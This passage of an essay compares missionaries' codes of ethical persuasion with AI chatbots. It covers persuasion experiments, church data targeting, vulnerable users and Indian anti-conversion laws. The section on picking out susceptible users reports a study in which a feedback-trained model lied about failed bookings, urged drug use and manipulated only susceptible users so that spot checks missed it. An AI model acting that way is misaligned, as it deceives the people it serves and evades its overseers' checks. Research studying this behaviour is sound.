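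Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

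The hidden persuasion hardly worked. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical ballot, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One open argument at the end of the eight weeks moved another group by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, although the researchers had added features to bring up the economy more often. Most of the others got only a passing remark or two. Even so, the group rated the assistant as somewhat more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

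This is reassuring about a company that slips its opinions into conversations about something else, but less so about people who raise a subject themselves, as someone with doubts about their faith might. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that four weeks is a short time to interact with an AI.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system can change anyone's religious belief. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, but it had only 53 participants. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* linked learning about advances in AI to a loss of religious conviction, but it did not involve an AI system arguing with anyone.

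Findings about political persuasion may not carry over to religion. Someone can move ten points on rent control without changing the rest of his life, whereas a convert may have to face his parents and find new friends, which suggests that effects on religion would be smaller. But someone who is already wavering in his faith and asks a chatbot for advice may be easier to persuade than the average survey participant.

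### Cheap and tireless persuasion

The codes leave out a good deal because a missionary gets tired and can visit only so many houses in a day. The canvassers in the 2026 experiment earned £140 an hour and held one conversation at a time. An AI system can hold thousands at once, at very little cost each. A method that would be a minor nuisance when one person used it could then reach much of a country in a week.

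Scale matters particularly for mistakes. A preacher who is wrong about Catholic doctrine misleads a congregation, but an error in a widely used model can recur wherever people ask the same question. Under the Catholic and Pentecostal delegates' rule against avoidable ignorance, developers should therefore check more than preachers do. Developers can also correct a model for all its users, while a mission society has to retrain its people one by one.

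Another problem is how much material an AI can present in a single conversation. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the newest models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation and the participants about 120. Thiessen's rationality criterion forbids only persuasion that bypasses reason entirely. Making many claims doesn't do that, because each claim is a reason of sorts, but no listener can examine 37 claims in fifteen minutes.

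The Greek appeal court worried that Kokkinakis argued too skilfully for Mrs Kyriakaki. That worry makes more sense when the persuader is an AI system that can produce an answer to any objection in under a second.

One remedy would be a speed limit. The 2026 experiment suggests that it would work, since the AI lost about four points when it had to write like a human. A limit would inconvenience someone who wants a full account of the evidence on rent control, but it makes more sense for a system arguing for a conclusion, such as a campaign's chatbot. It also fits the churches' rule that converts should have time to reflect.

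### Persuasion without conviction

Witness means telling others what one believes. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but it would have to hold contradictory beliefs to be sincere in all the persuasion experiments. Lin and colleagues had chatbots praise Harris to some voters and Trump to others. AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* shows that it can also talk people into them.

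A persuader doesn't seem to need to be sincere, or even human, to change people's minds, at least in text. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked with an AI that argued against a doubtful belief they held. It worked about equally well whether they were told it was an AI tool or a human expert.

A missionary's conviction also limits what she will argue for. A Baptist is unlikely to argue for atheism at the next house, even if somebody offers to pay her. She also makes sacrifices for her beliefs, and listeners can take that into account. Anyone who knew that Kokkinakis had been arrested more than sixty times could be fairly sure that he meant what he said.

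Conscience can make people refuse orders too. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recall, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. If a mission society had told thousands of members to do the same, some of them would surely have refused or complained to a newspaper. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, which partly substitutes for a conscience, but they choose which requests it refuses, so the training offers little protection against the developers themselves.

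Because of this difference, two rules don't make much sense when applied to a model. Thiessen's motivation criterion requires the persuader to act from love, and the Christian Muslim Forum requires honesty about one's faith and motives. Both rules can still apply to the people who gave the model its instructions, and a user can reasonably want to know what those people hoped to achieve.

A chatbot's lack of conviction has one benefit. A missionary who thinks a soul is in danger finds it hard to leave an argument unfinished and would probably present the other side poorly. A chatbot has no such urgency unless someone builds it in, and it can give the best case against what it has just said if a user asks.

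### Training for a measured result

Thiessen's criterion on results discourages evangelists from judging themselves by their success, and so does the churches' 2011 view that conversion is the work of the Holy Spirit.

Hackenburg and colleagues built a system on the opposite principle. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A small model trained this way became at least as persuasive as a much larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o.

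Religious leaders have also counted converts, and David Berg published figures for flirty fishing. But even Berg's recruiters presumably cared about other things too, while the selection procedure gave no weight to whether a reply was true, kind or fair. It would select a false claim over a true one if the false claim changed people's views more.

A model can also become more persuasive without outsiders being able to tell whether anyone intended it. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted people's views. The more persuasive version also had a lower share of accurate claims, by 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training, but it doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to explain these differences.

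The criteria on motive and results are in one respect easier to apply to AI than to missionaries. A developer has to specify what its training rewards, and an auditor could read that specification, whereas no one can inspect a missionary's motives. Vargiu and Nai expect openness about training objectives to become part of election regulation. A developer who took the churches' view seriously would not reward a model for winning agreement. The developer might instead test whether users could describe the arguments on both sides after a conversation, without measuring which side they chose.

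That alone would not be enough, because a model can learn to persuade from training that rewards something else, such as users' approval. Developers would still have to test how persuasive their finished models are.

### A few suppliers in place of many missions

Under Thiessen's Golden Rule, people who claim a right to seek converts must allow others the same right. This works fairly well when there are many missions of modest size. If a Jehovah's Witness visits someone on Monday, an Orthodox neighbour can visit on Tuesday to explain why the Witness was wrong.

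By contrast, five companies have more than 95 percent of the AI market and over 1.5 billion weekly users, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Brigham Young University, tested how evenly 20 models treat 14 religious and non-religious identities. They wrote to each model as a lifelong member of one group who now felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. An AI judge scored how encouraging each answer was, and six human raters largely agreed with its scores on a sample.

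No model campaigned for a change of religion, but none treated all the groups alike. On average, the models supported joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it. Nearly all discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave.

This isn't necessarily prejudice. Some religions don't accept converts, and an honest adviser might well mention that former Jehovah's Witnesses often describe leaving as painful. The researchers asked single questions with no chat history, and did not measure whether the answers influenced anybody. Still, a Witness today cannot reply to what a chatbot tells his neighbour in private, whereas Kokkinakis could have argued with an Orthodox priest who warned people against him.

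Equal access to the technology would only partly solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even if every church and party could use the best models, suppliers would still gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A small church can run its own persuasive model, as the experiment with the small model showed, but it can't easily get people to talk to the model.

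Competition does provide some restraint. The companies' models disagree about several religions, including Buddhism, so a user who consults two of them may get different advice. Users also react to bias. They were less willing to keep using the assistant in the universal basic income experiment, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was partisan. But users can react only to bias they notice, and a slight, consistent preference shared by all the main suppliers would be hard to detect because users would have nothing to compare it with.

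A developer could apply the Golden Rule by imagining that a rival with the opposite opinions owned the most popular assistant. If the developer would object to that assistant steering people, it should not let its own assistant steer them.

### Whose freedom is at stake?

The European Court of Human Rights protected Kokkinakis's attempt to convince his neighbour because he was manifesting a belief. An AI system has no religion to manifest, so a rule that stops it from preaching doesn't take religious freedom away from the system itself. At first sight, then, governments and companies can restrict AI much more freely than they can restrict missionaries.

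But there are people at both ends of the conversation. A teenager in a strict household who asks a chatbot why people become atheists or Muslims is using her own freedom to inquire. A rule that lets the chatbot tell her only to consult her parents restricts that freedom.

Operators have beliefs as well. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria, runs a chatbot called Apostle Stephen. When a writer for Asia Times (2026) asked it about congregations in Coventry, it asked for his name, email address and phone number. He declined, and it insisted. The church has as much right to explain its faith through a chatbot as through a leaflet. A government that banned the chatbot would be restricting the church, but requiring the chatbot to accept a refusal would burden the church very little.

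People who open Apostle Stephen know roughly what to expect, but someone who asks a general-purpose assistant to compare two religions has not come to hear what its developer believes. The developer may have a right to publish its opinions, but that right is a weak justification for working them into an answer that the user takes to be impartial.

### Do rules about means depend on who uses them?

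One reply is that none of these differences matters much. Most of the rules in the codes limit how people may persuade, and they exist to protect the listener. If it is wrong for a preacher to frighten a widow into joining his church, it is also wrong to build a chatbot that does so, because she is equally frightened either way. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is similar in that it can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation.

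The reply is right about deception, threats and bribes. By the same reasoning, deception can't be excused by saying that a chatbot has no beliefs and so cannot lie. The user still ends up with a false belief, and the developer and operator are the ones who could have prevented it.

It works less well for rules that depend on degree, such as limits on "excessive" pressure, because they were written for human persuaders, who need to sleep and have other people to see. Kokkinakis spent ten or fifteen minutes in Mrs Kyriakaki's house, which most people would call a short visit. In about the same time, the AI in the 2026 experiments made three times as many claims as it did when limited to a human writing pace.

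## Which audiences are vulnerable, and what do they need protecting from?

The Greek courts thought Mrs Kyriakaki needed protection because she knew less doctrine than her visitor. Churches and interfaith groups have usually focused on clearer cases, such as children, hospital patients and refugees. These people face different dangers, so a missionary learns little from a general instruction to be careful with the vulnerable.

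### What the codes are guarding against

The Oslo Coalition names children, women, and refugees and asylum seekers as groups that may be vulnerable or disempowered. Children get the strictest protection. As a general rule, missionaries should not direct their work at minors unless both the child and the parents have given informed, explicit consent. If a child wants to convert, the organisation should talk to the parents and try to keep the family on good terms. The Coalition also wants missionaries to respect the child's development as "a free adherent to any religion or none". That is hard to reconcile with requiring parental consent when a fifteen-year-old has already made up her mind, and the Coalition mostly defers to local views about when a child becomes an adult.

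The danger to women often comes from their own families. A missionary who knows that a woman's husband or father may turn against her if she converts should do everything possible to prevent the conflict, and help her if it happens anyway. The decision is still hers, including when her husband converts and she wants to keep her old religion.

Asylum seekers may take an invitation to church as a promise of a residence permit. Converting can also endanger them if the authorities later send them home. The very poor may not feel able to assert their own religion in front of the people who feed them, so the Coalition asks charity staff to make sure that any interest in the charity's religion is genuine.

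In their principle on healing, the World Council of Churches, Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and World Evangelical Alliance allow Christians to minister to the sick, because they regard healing as an integral part of Christian witness. They ask for discernment, and forbid Christians to exploit people's vulnerability and need for healing. A Pentecostal could presumably pray with a cancer patient who wanted it, but not tell him that he would recover if he joined her church. Neither their text nor the Christian Muslim Forum's mentions the bereaved, but the Forum's rule against manipulating people in a personal crisis covers them.

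### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

People can be considered vulnerable because they belong to a certain group or because of what is happening to them at the time. The Oslo Coalition uses both ideas. It lists vulnerable groups, and its rule on time to reflect depends on a person's situation.

A list is easier to apply. A missionary can usually tell a child from an adult, and a supervisor can check whether he did. But lists are crude. The Coalition's list covers a refugee who used to lecture in theology but not a surgeon whose wife died last week, though the surgeon may be much easier to sway this month. Grief is also missing from the list in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The Coalition's list includes women, who are half of humanity, though the Coalition says only that they may be disempowered in many cultures.

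Judging vulnerability by a person's situation gives a better answer for both the lecturer and the surgeon, and the surgeon's special protection ends when he recovers. But a missionary who wants to spare the surgeon's feelings has to know about his wife, and a missionary who wants to exploit them needs the same information.

### Missionaries and asylum seekers in Norway

Norwegian newspapers had been arguing about missionary work among asylum seekers since at least 2000, when one ran a headline about a Pentecostal church "capturing" Muslims. In *Christian Missionaries and Asylum Seekers*, Stene (2016) studied what the missionaries did and what they thought of guidelines like the Oslo Coalition's. She did most of her fieldwork in 2014, attending sermons and interviewing leaders, members and church employees. Her cases included a group she called the Jesus Group, a congregation led by a council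 of male elders, the Church of Norway and the Latter-day Saints.

She also asked officials at the Immigration Appeals Board how common conversion was. They had no proper statistics but estimated that about 750 appeals between 2001 and 2014 cited a recent conversion to Christianity as new information. About 700 of these came from people with Iranian or Afghan backgrounds, most of them Muslims. The estimate leaves out anyone who converted without mentioning it in an appeal.

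Stene found that some missionaries hastened conversions, while others offered practical care that might eventually lead to conversion. The groups had very different views of their role, according to the introduction to her article in the Nordic Journal of Human Rights (2016). They knew the regulations for reception centres but did not all approve of them. One member of the Jesus Group, who worked in a hospital, insisted on performing exorcisms there. A similar group had a handout stating that God would not be held back "by our limitations or by national law".

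The missionaries seldom used the language of human rights treaties, though debates about rights had influenced them. How they saw asylum seekers affected both their priorities and their attitude to the guidelines. This is a problem for any code that relies on a label such as "vulnerable", because two missionaries can agree that asylum seekers are vulnerable, yet one may conclude that asylum seekers need to be left in peace and the other that they urgently need Christ.

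The rule on time to reflect is more concrete, but it too can become vague in practice. In 2016 the Church of Norway's bishops issued guidance on baptising asylum seekers that referred to "some time" without saying how much. In April 2017 the national board of Normisjon, a Norwegian mission organisation, adopted the Oslo Coalition's ground rules, including the section on asylum seekers. That shows that at least one mission body took the rules seriously, but it doesn't show how its missionaries behaved afterwards.

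Stene did not study how asylum seekers responded to the missionaries, so her findings cannot show how many felt pressured and how many welcomed the company.

### Does protection deny adults the right to choose?

Calling an adult vulnerable can be insulting. A man who has found his way from Afghanistan to Sweden is probably capable of deciding whether to go to a Bible study. If missionaries avoid him because he belongs to a group listed as vulnerable, he loses the chance to hear them and decide for himself, and perhaps to make some friends.

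Research on converts gives this objection some support. For *Living in the Borderland*, Morgan (2024) spent three years with a Church of Sweden Bible study group, most of whose members were Hazaras from Afghanistan who had come to Sweden as unaccompanied minors. He disputes the common view that such people convert merely to improve their chances of asylum. *Listening to the voices* (Lorensen and Buch-Hansen, 2018) likewise found complex motives among Middle Eastern asylum seekers, including a young Iranian woman living "underground".

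When asylum seekers convert, critics of missionaries may think they were too weak to resist, while critics of asylum seekers may think they were cunning enough to fake it. These suspicions don't fit together well, but both groups discount what the converts say about their own beliefs. The Greek courts treated Airman Kafkas in much the same way.

The Oslo Coalition has a partial answer. It calls the freedom to have or adopt a religion of one's choice the most fundamental right in this area, and most of its rules for adults limit how missionaries behave rather than what adults may hear. A missionary can tell an asylum seeker that the church cannot get him a permit and still invite him, and he loses only a false hope. Giving him time, information and an easy way to say no is also hard to call paternalistic.

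The objection is stronger against rules that discourage missionaries from approaching someone at all. These rules make sense for young children, who have parents to decide for them, and made some sense for the airmen in *Larissis*, who could not easily walk away from an officer. A grieving or homeless adult can walk away from a stranger with a leaflet, and may be pleased that somebody stopped to talk. The greater worry is that someone will seek him out because of his trouble and then use it to win him over.

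### Finding people in crisis with commercial data

Some American churches have used commercial data to seek out vulnerable people. *Churches look for new members, with help from personal online data*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report published by Fox Business, described Gloo, a Colorado company that helps churches advertise to people who may be receptive. Churches said that people in a personal crisis were the most likely to be open to them. Gloo claimed in its marketing materials that it could predict who might have a marriage in trouble, suffer from depression or anxiety, or be prone to drug addiction. The advertisers were thus looking for the same vulnerability that the codes treat as a reason for restraint.

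Gloo said it had profiles of about 245 million people in the United States. To find troubled marriages, it looked for what 30,000 divorced couples had in common, such as high credit-card activity and recent travel bookings. It then found more than 33 million married Americans who behaved similarly. Plenty of happily married people use credit cards and go on holiday, so many of these predictions must have been wrong. For one church near Kansas City, Gloo predicted that 26 percent of people within five miles were likely to experience an opioid addiction, which is hard to believe.

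The churches had a serious defence. Randy Frazee, that church's lead pastor, compared the effort to searching for one lost sheep, and said there were many people "in pain and isolated". A Texas pastor told the Journal about a woman who had lost a relative to Covid-19. Gloo put her in touch with his church, where she joined a grief support group and then decided to attend on Sunday. If the group helped her, it would be odd to wish she had never heard of it. Gloo said it had a moral imperative to give churches the same technology large companies use. It also said it followed state privacy laws and did not reveal people's names or exact locations to users of outside data.

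Whether the person was looking for help makes a difference. Gloo bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for phrases such as "how to deal with grief", and passed on the details of those who filled in a form. Someone who searches for that phrase wants an answer, and a church may offer one, but someone whose credit-card records resemble those of divorced people has asked for nothing. People who search can still be misled. Scott Beck, Gloo's founder, told Baptist News Global that a person who searched for "divorce" would see an advertisement headed "Restore Your Marriage" instead of one for a divorce lawyer. Some of those people may be trying to get away from a violent husband.

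Targeting may not work very well. The Seventh-day Adventist Church wrote advertisements for hospital patients and other people in distress, but Sam Neves, one of its officials, told the Journal that general advertisements got more responses. This fits the experiments in which personal information added little to an AI system's persuasiveness.

After the Journal began asking questions, Gloo said it had stopped using mental health data, and one of its largest data suppliers ended its contract with the company. Bad publicity seems to have had more effect on these decisions than any code of conduct.

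The Baptist Paper's *Faith-based tech company faces $438M in losses since 2013* (2026) reports that Gloo had 30,000 churches on its platform in 2021 and about 140,000 churches and ministry leaders in 2026. The company has lost so much money that it told regulators there was substantial doubt about its survival. (Roughly) Daily's *I once wanted to become an atheist, but I gave up*, which excerpts an article by the journalist Alex Ashley, reports that Gloo presented an early version of a "spiritually safe" chatbot called Aspen in 2024. A company with both profiles and a chatbot could find a grieving person and then have the chatbot talk to them.

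### How a model can learn to pick out susceptible users

Gloo's customers decided to look for people in crisis, but an AI system can start treating such people differently without anyone deciding that it should.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained a small language model, which its developer had already trained to be helpful and safe, to earn good ratings from users. Another language model simulated the users. Some wanted to talk about personal problems, and others wanted to book a trip, get advice about something harmful they were considering, or discuss politics.

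The model learned to do whatever raised its ratings. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it encouraged harmful habits. In one conversation, it told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the work week.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users harder to win over, so that manipulating them would lower the ratings. Even when only 2 percent remained susceptible, the model learned to recognise those users from clues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

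Under this kind of training, the model learns which users respond to manipulation without anyone having to list vulnerable people. A developer who checked a random sample of a hundred conversations would on average see two with susceptible users, and could easily conclude that the model was safe. In the experiments, adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

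The experiment shows what can happen, but not how often. The users were simulated, and the model was trained directly on their approval, whereas companies usually combine several kinds of feedback. Still, it suggests that developers could give a model the same request from a confident user and from a frightened or lonely one, and check whether the second gets worse advice, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

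### Children and users with delusions

Many of the people who confide in chatbots are young. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites research finding that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion and that one in eight adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice. These figures don't measure how many young people are harmed by this exposure. Some of these young people may also have nobody else to ask.

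The Oslo rule on minors needs some adjustment for chatbots, because it concerns missionary work directed at children, and a chatbot mostly answers children who have come to it. Requiring parental consent before a chatbot explained what Buddhists believe would keep many children from getting help with homework. But the rule's purpose still applies if the chatbot starts to recommend a religion or tells a child that his parents are wrong to object. A chatbot also often has no clear indication that a user is a child, whereas a missionary can usually see that he is talking to one.

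Users with delusions are vulnerable in a different way, because conversations with a chatbot can reinforce their beliefs. RAND describes an analysis of 43 such cases, which people call "AI psychosis". Some users believed they were communicating with the universe or a higher power. These selected cases cannot show how common this is, or whether the users would have become ill anyway.

The missionary codes were written to restrain people who want to change a listener's mind. But someone with a delusion may need protection from a chatbot that agrees with everything he says. Sycophancy is more dangerous for him than argument, so a rule that simply told chatbots to respect users' beliefs would increase the danger.

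Religion makes this harder, since millions of healthy people believe that God speaks to them. An assistant that treated every such report as a symptom would insult them and often be wrong. It can deny being a god or a channel to one without deciding whether a user's report is a symptom. It can also respond to signs of danger, such as a user who has stopped sleeping or plans to hurt somebody, whatever the user's religion.

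Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

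The states still have to prove their claims. OpenAI's limited reply treats vulnerability as membership of a group. Age-based protections may help a fourteen-year-old boy, but not a forty-year-old man who has come to believe that ChatGPT is sending him messages from God. Protecting him depends on noticing what is happening in the conversation.

### Should an assistant act on a guess about grief?

Suppose a woman called Margaret asks a general-purpose assistant how to close a man's bank account. A few days later she asks for recipes for one person, and then, at three in the morning, whether the dead can hear us. She has not mentioned a death, but the assistant could reasonably infer that her husband has died.

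The assistant could ignore the inference and briskly compare beliefs about the afterlife, as it might for a student. That would treat her like everybody else, but it would be unkind if the guess is right. Declining to discuss death and giving her a helpline number would be worse, because the assistant would be deciding that a grieving adult cannot handle a question she chose to ask.

Using the inference can be good or bad, depending on the purpose. A model trained like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment might tell her that her husband hears every word, because that would please her. A church's chatbot might respond by inviting her to a service. Both would use her grief to get something from her, even if the invitation was sincere.

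If the assistant suspects that she is vulnerable, it should probably change its manner and pace but not the conclusion it leads her towards. It can answer gently, explain that many religious traditions hold that the dead can hear us and that others disagree, and ask whether she would like to hear more about any of them. If she then says she plans to sell the house or join a new church this week, it can suggest taking some time first. With this approach, the assistant would press people less when it guesses they are vulnerable, but would still tell them everything they asked for.

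The assistant should also remember that it may be wrong. Margaret might be a solicitor's clerk who lives alone and has been reading a ghost story. A gentle answer would do her no harm, but condolences would embarrass her, so the assistant shouldn't announce its guess. It also shouldn't pass the guess to the operator or an advertiser, who might use it as Gloo's customers used their predictions.

This approach may not give Margaret the assurance she wants, that her husband can hear her. A priest who believes this can say so honestly, and it might comfort her more than any careful account of what different people think. The assistant can't speak from belief in that way, but if she mentions a faith of her own, it can suggest that she talk to someone who shares it.

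## When does help or reward become an improper inducement?

Poor, sick and lonely people are easier to influence with gifts, so the codes that protect them also restrict what a missionary may give. Hardly anyone defends paying for converts, but it is harder to say when ordinary kindness, a school place or a cheap subscription amounts to payment.

### What is wrong with a bought conversion?

Suppose a landlord offers to halve a tenant's rent if she becomes a Methodist. The offer gives her a good reason to call herself a Methodist and go to chapel on Sundays, but no new reason to think Methodist teaching is true, because its truth doesn't depend on her rent. She probably couldn't make herself believe it for the money even if she tried, just as nobody could come to believe for a thousand pounds that the number of stars is even. The offer can get her to profess the faith, but a sincere Methodist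 would also want her to believe it.

John Locke used a similar argument against religious persecution in 1689. He thought penalties could make people conform but couldn't change what they believed. Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman, replied the next year that penalties could work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. His reply applies to gifts too. A tenant who goes to chapel for the cheap rent also hears the sermons, and she may eventually find them convincing. Her belief would then be based on the sermons and could be sincere.

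The landlord's offer would still distort her thinking, because she keeps the discount only if she reaches one conclusion. She has a motive not to look hard at the objections, and if she remains unconvinced she must either lie or pay more. If he had paid her for listening to four sermons, whatever she concluded, she could make up her own mind and be honest about the result. Even that might still be a bad thing to do to someone desperate for money.

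### Rules for relief work

Relief agencies start from the rule that help comes without conditions. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement and several large charities drew up a code of conduct for disaster relief in 1994, and hundreds of organisations have since signed it, many of them religious. Under its third principle, aid "will not be used to further a particular political or religious standpoint". The explanation printed under it is narrower. Signatories may hold religious opinions but may not make help depend on whether the recipient accepts them. A church that feeds everybody equally, and hopes some will come to admire its faith, obeys the explanation but arguably breaks the principle.

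The Oslo Coalition is stricter with that church, because the Coalition calls charity "an end in itself" and says nobody should regard it as a means to convert people. Charities should not expect recipients, even implicitly, to attend worship or say that they accept the donors' religion. They also should not combine charity with preaching in a way that leaves people no choice about whether to listen. The Coalition accepts that religious groups may promote their beliefs in their own schools, but says they should not use education merely to gain a foothold in another religious community.

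Religious charities usually keep preaching optional by separating it from aid in time or place. American rules have long required this of religious charities that receive federal money. A church can serve lunch at noon and hold a Bible study at two, as long as nobody has to attend the study to get the lunch. An inspector can easily check whether a church follows this rule, but the rule doesn't remove all the pressure. If the pastor who hands out the food can see who stays for the Bible study, a hungry man may decide it's safer to stay.

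Thiessen argues that the greater a person's need, the more careful the missionary must be not to exploit it. A free English class for comfortable pensioners could reasonably end with an invitation to church, but a field hospital after an earthquake probably shouldn't invite its patients, at least until they have somewhere else to go.

Many Christians object that service is part of their faith. The World Council of Churches, Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and World Evangelical Alliance call relief and health care an integral part of witness, in a principle that also rejects allurements. A nurse who treats cholera patients because she believes Christ told her to is practising her religion by treating them. If her employer made her hide her reasons, she would be less honest with her patients. This is a good objection to rules that require silence, but the Oslo rules allow a charity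 to answer genuine questions about its affiliation. If a patient asks the nurse why she came, she can tell him, and go on treating him in the same way whatever he thinks of her answer.

### How Indian law widened "allurement"

Thiessen advises against enforcing his criteria by law, partly because governments easily misuse such laws. Indian states have had laws against improper conversion for almost sixty years. In 1967, Odisha, then called Orissa, passed the first such state law since independence, and Madhya Pradesh followed in 1968. The *Madhya Pradesh Dharma Swatantrya Adhiniyam, 1968* (Madhya Pradesh Gazette, 1968) defines allurement as the offer of a temptation in the form of a gift, gratification or material benefit, which is fairly close to the ordinary idea of a bribe.

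Officials in Baloda-Bazar, then in Madhya Pradesh, prosecuted a clergyman named Stainislaus under that law. He argued that it violated Article 25 of the constitution, which protects the right to "profess, practise and propagate" religion. The state's high court rejected his argument, saying that the law protected everyone's religious freedom, including that of people whom others might convert by force, fraud or allurement. The Orissa High Court had already struck down its own state's law, partly because the definition of inducement was so vague that it might cover many ordinary ways of seeking converts.

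In *Rev. Stainislaus vs. State of Madhya Pradesh & Ors* (1977), five judges of the Supreme Court of India upheld both laws. They held that Article 25 allows people to spread a religion "by an exposition of its tenets", but gives nobody a fundamental right to convert another person. They said that purposely undertaking to convert someone would impinge on that person's freedom of conscience. They also held that the states could pass these laws to protect public order, because reports of forced conversion might stir up violence between communities.

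The judges' distinction is difficult to apply, because explaining the tenets may itself convince a listener to convert. Sixteen years later, in *Kokkinakis*, the European Court of Human Rights came close to the opposite view when it protected the right to try to convince one's neighbour. The Indian judges framed the appeals as two questions, one about Article 25 and one about the powers of the states, and neither question directly covered the Orissa court's complaint that the definition was vague.

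State legislatures have made the definition much wider since then. The Maharashtra Government Gazette's *The Maharashtra Freedom of Religion Act, 2026* (2026), published on 30 July, keeps gifts and material benefits and adds:

- employment;
- free education at a school or college run by a religious body;
- a promise to marry;
- a "better lifestyle" or divine healing;
- portraying a religion's practices in a detrimental way compared with another's;
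- "glorifying one religion" compared with another.

The last two are not benefits. A preacher who tells a Hindu that Christianity is the better religion is offering an opinion, perhaps with reasons, but the Act treats it the same way as a gift of cash. The 1977 judgment allows people to expound the tenets of their religion, but it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a missionary religion without glorifying it. Promising divine healing in return for baptism is exploitation, but a Pentecostal who says that God heals the sick is only stating a Pentecostal belief. The Act does not distinguish between the two. It also counts the threat of "divine displeasure" as coercion, which would cover many sermons.

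The penalty is seven years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees. The fine rises to 500,000 rupees if the convert is a woman, a minor, a person of unsound mind or a member of the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for historically disadvantaged groups. A married couple who convert together count as a "mass conversion". Anyone who intends to convert must give sixty days' notice, which officials display publicly while they invite objections. Relatives can go to the police, who must register their complaint. The accused then has to prove that the conversion was lawful, which makes this law easier for a relative like Mrs Kyriakaki's husband to use than the Greek one.

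Chhattisgarh, which split from Madhya Pradesh in 2000 and kept the 1968 law, replaced it in 2026. Scroll's *Chhattisgarh passes stricter anti-conversion bill with penalties of life term* (2026) reports that the new law extends the definition of allurement to free education, medical facilities and promises of a better lifestyle, and sets a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. The Pioneer's *Chhattisgarh tables bill to curb religious conversions* reports that the state's deputy chief minister said allurement could also take digital forms. A church whose chatbot told a sick man in Chhattisgarh that his life would improve if he followed Christ might therefore have to worry about the new law.

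### The case for these laws, and how states use them

Supporters say the laws protect people who are too poor to refuse. In The Hitavada's *Illegal religious conversions will now be completely curbed in State* (2026), Chhattisgarh's chief minister, Vishnu Deo Sai, says the law will end the exploitation of people's illiteracy, poverty and ignorance. The Second Vatican Council was worried about the same people. A mother who must choose between her religion and her son's school fees is under real pressure, and a voluntary code doesn't protect her if the mission hasn't signed it.

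There is little evidence that this happens often. Religion Watch's *Religious conversion under pressure in India* notes that the government has never produced figures showing that forced conversion is widespread. Before Maharashtra passed its law, a minister claimed that his department had received more than 100,000 complaints about "love jihad", a phrase for relationships in which Muslim men allegedly seek to convert Hindu women. *Maharashtra's anti-conversion law* (Suryawanshi, 2026) reports that the department's committee found no such complaints of forced conversion, according to a response to a freedom of information request. Some victims may never complain, but that wouldn't explain the minister's figure. In the first reported case under the new law, police in Pune accused a 22-year-old man of pressing his under-age partner to adopt his religion. If true, this is serious, but it concerns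 pressure on a child, not a gift.

Critics say that the laws mainly harass minorities. D'Souza (2026) writes in *6 years* that they have spread to 13 states and led to thousands of arrests. Arrests alone don't prove misuse, since some of the accused may be guilty. The exemptions are stronger evidence for the critics' claim. PRS Legislative Research's *The Rajasthan Prohibition of Unlawful Conversion of Religion Bill, 2025* (2025), a fairly neutral analysis, shows that several states, including Karnataka and Uttar Pradesh, don't apply their laws to people who return to their previous religion. In those states, a missionary who gives a Hindu family rice to become Christian risks prison, but a Hindu group that gives the same family rice to come back does not break the conversion law. A rule meant to protect poor people from bribes would cover both. The High Court of Himachal Pradesh struck down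 such an exemption as irrational, but the state's 2019 law includes one again.

Some accusations also look improbable. In July 2026 the Supreme Court paused the prosecution of a man accused of forcing a family in Madhya Pradesh to convert to Islam, although he was said to be a Hindu himself (Jain, 2026, *MP Freedom Of Religion Act*). He may still stand trial.

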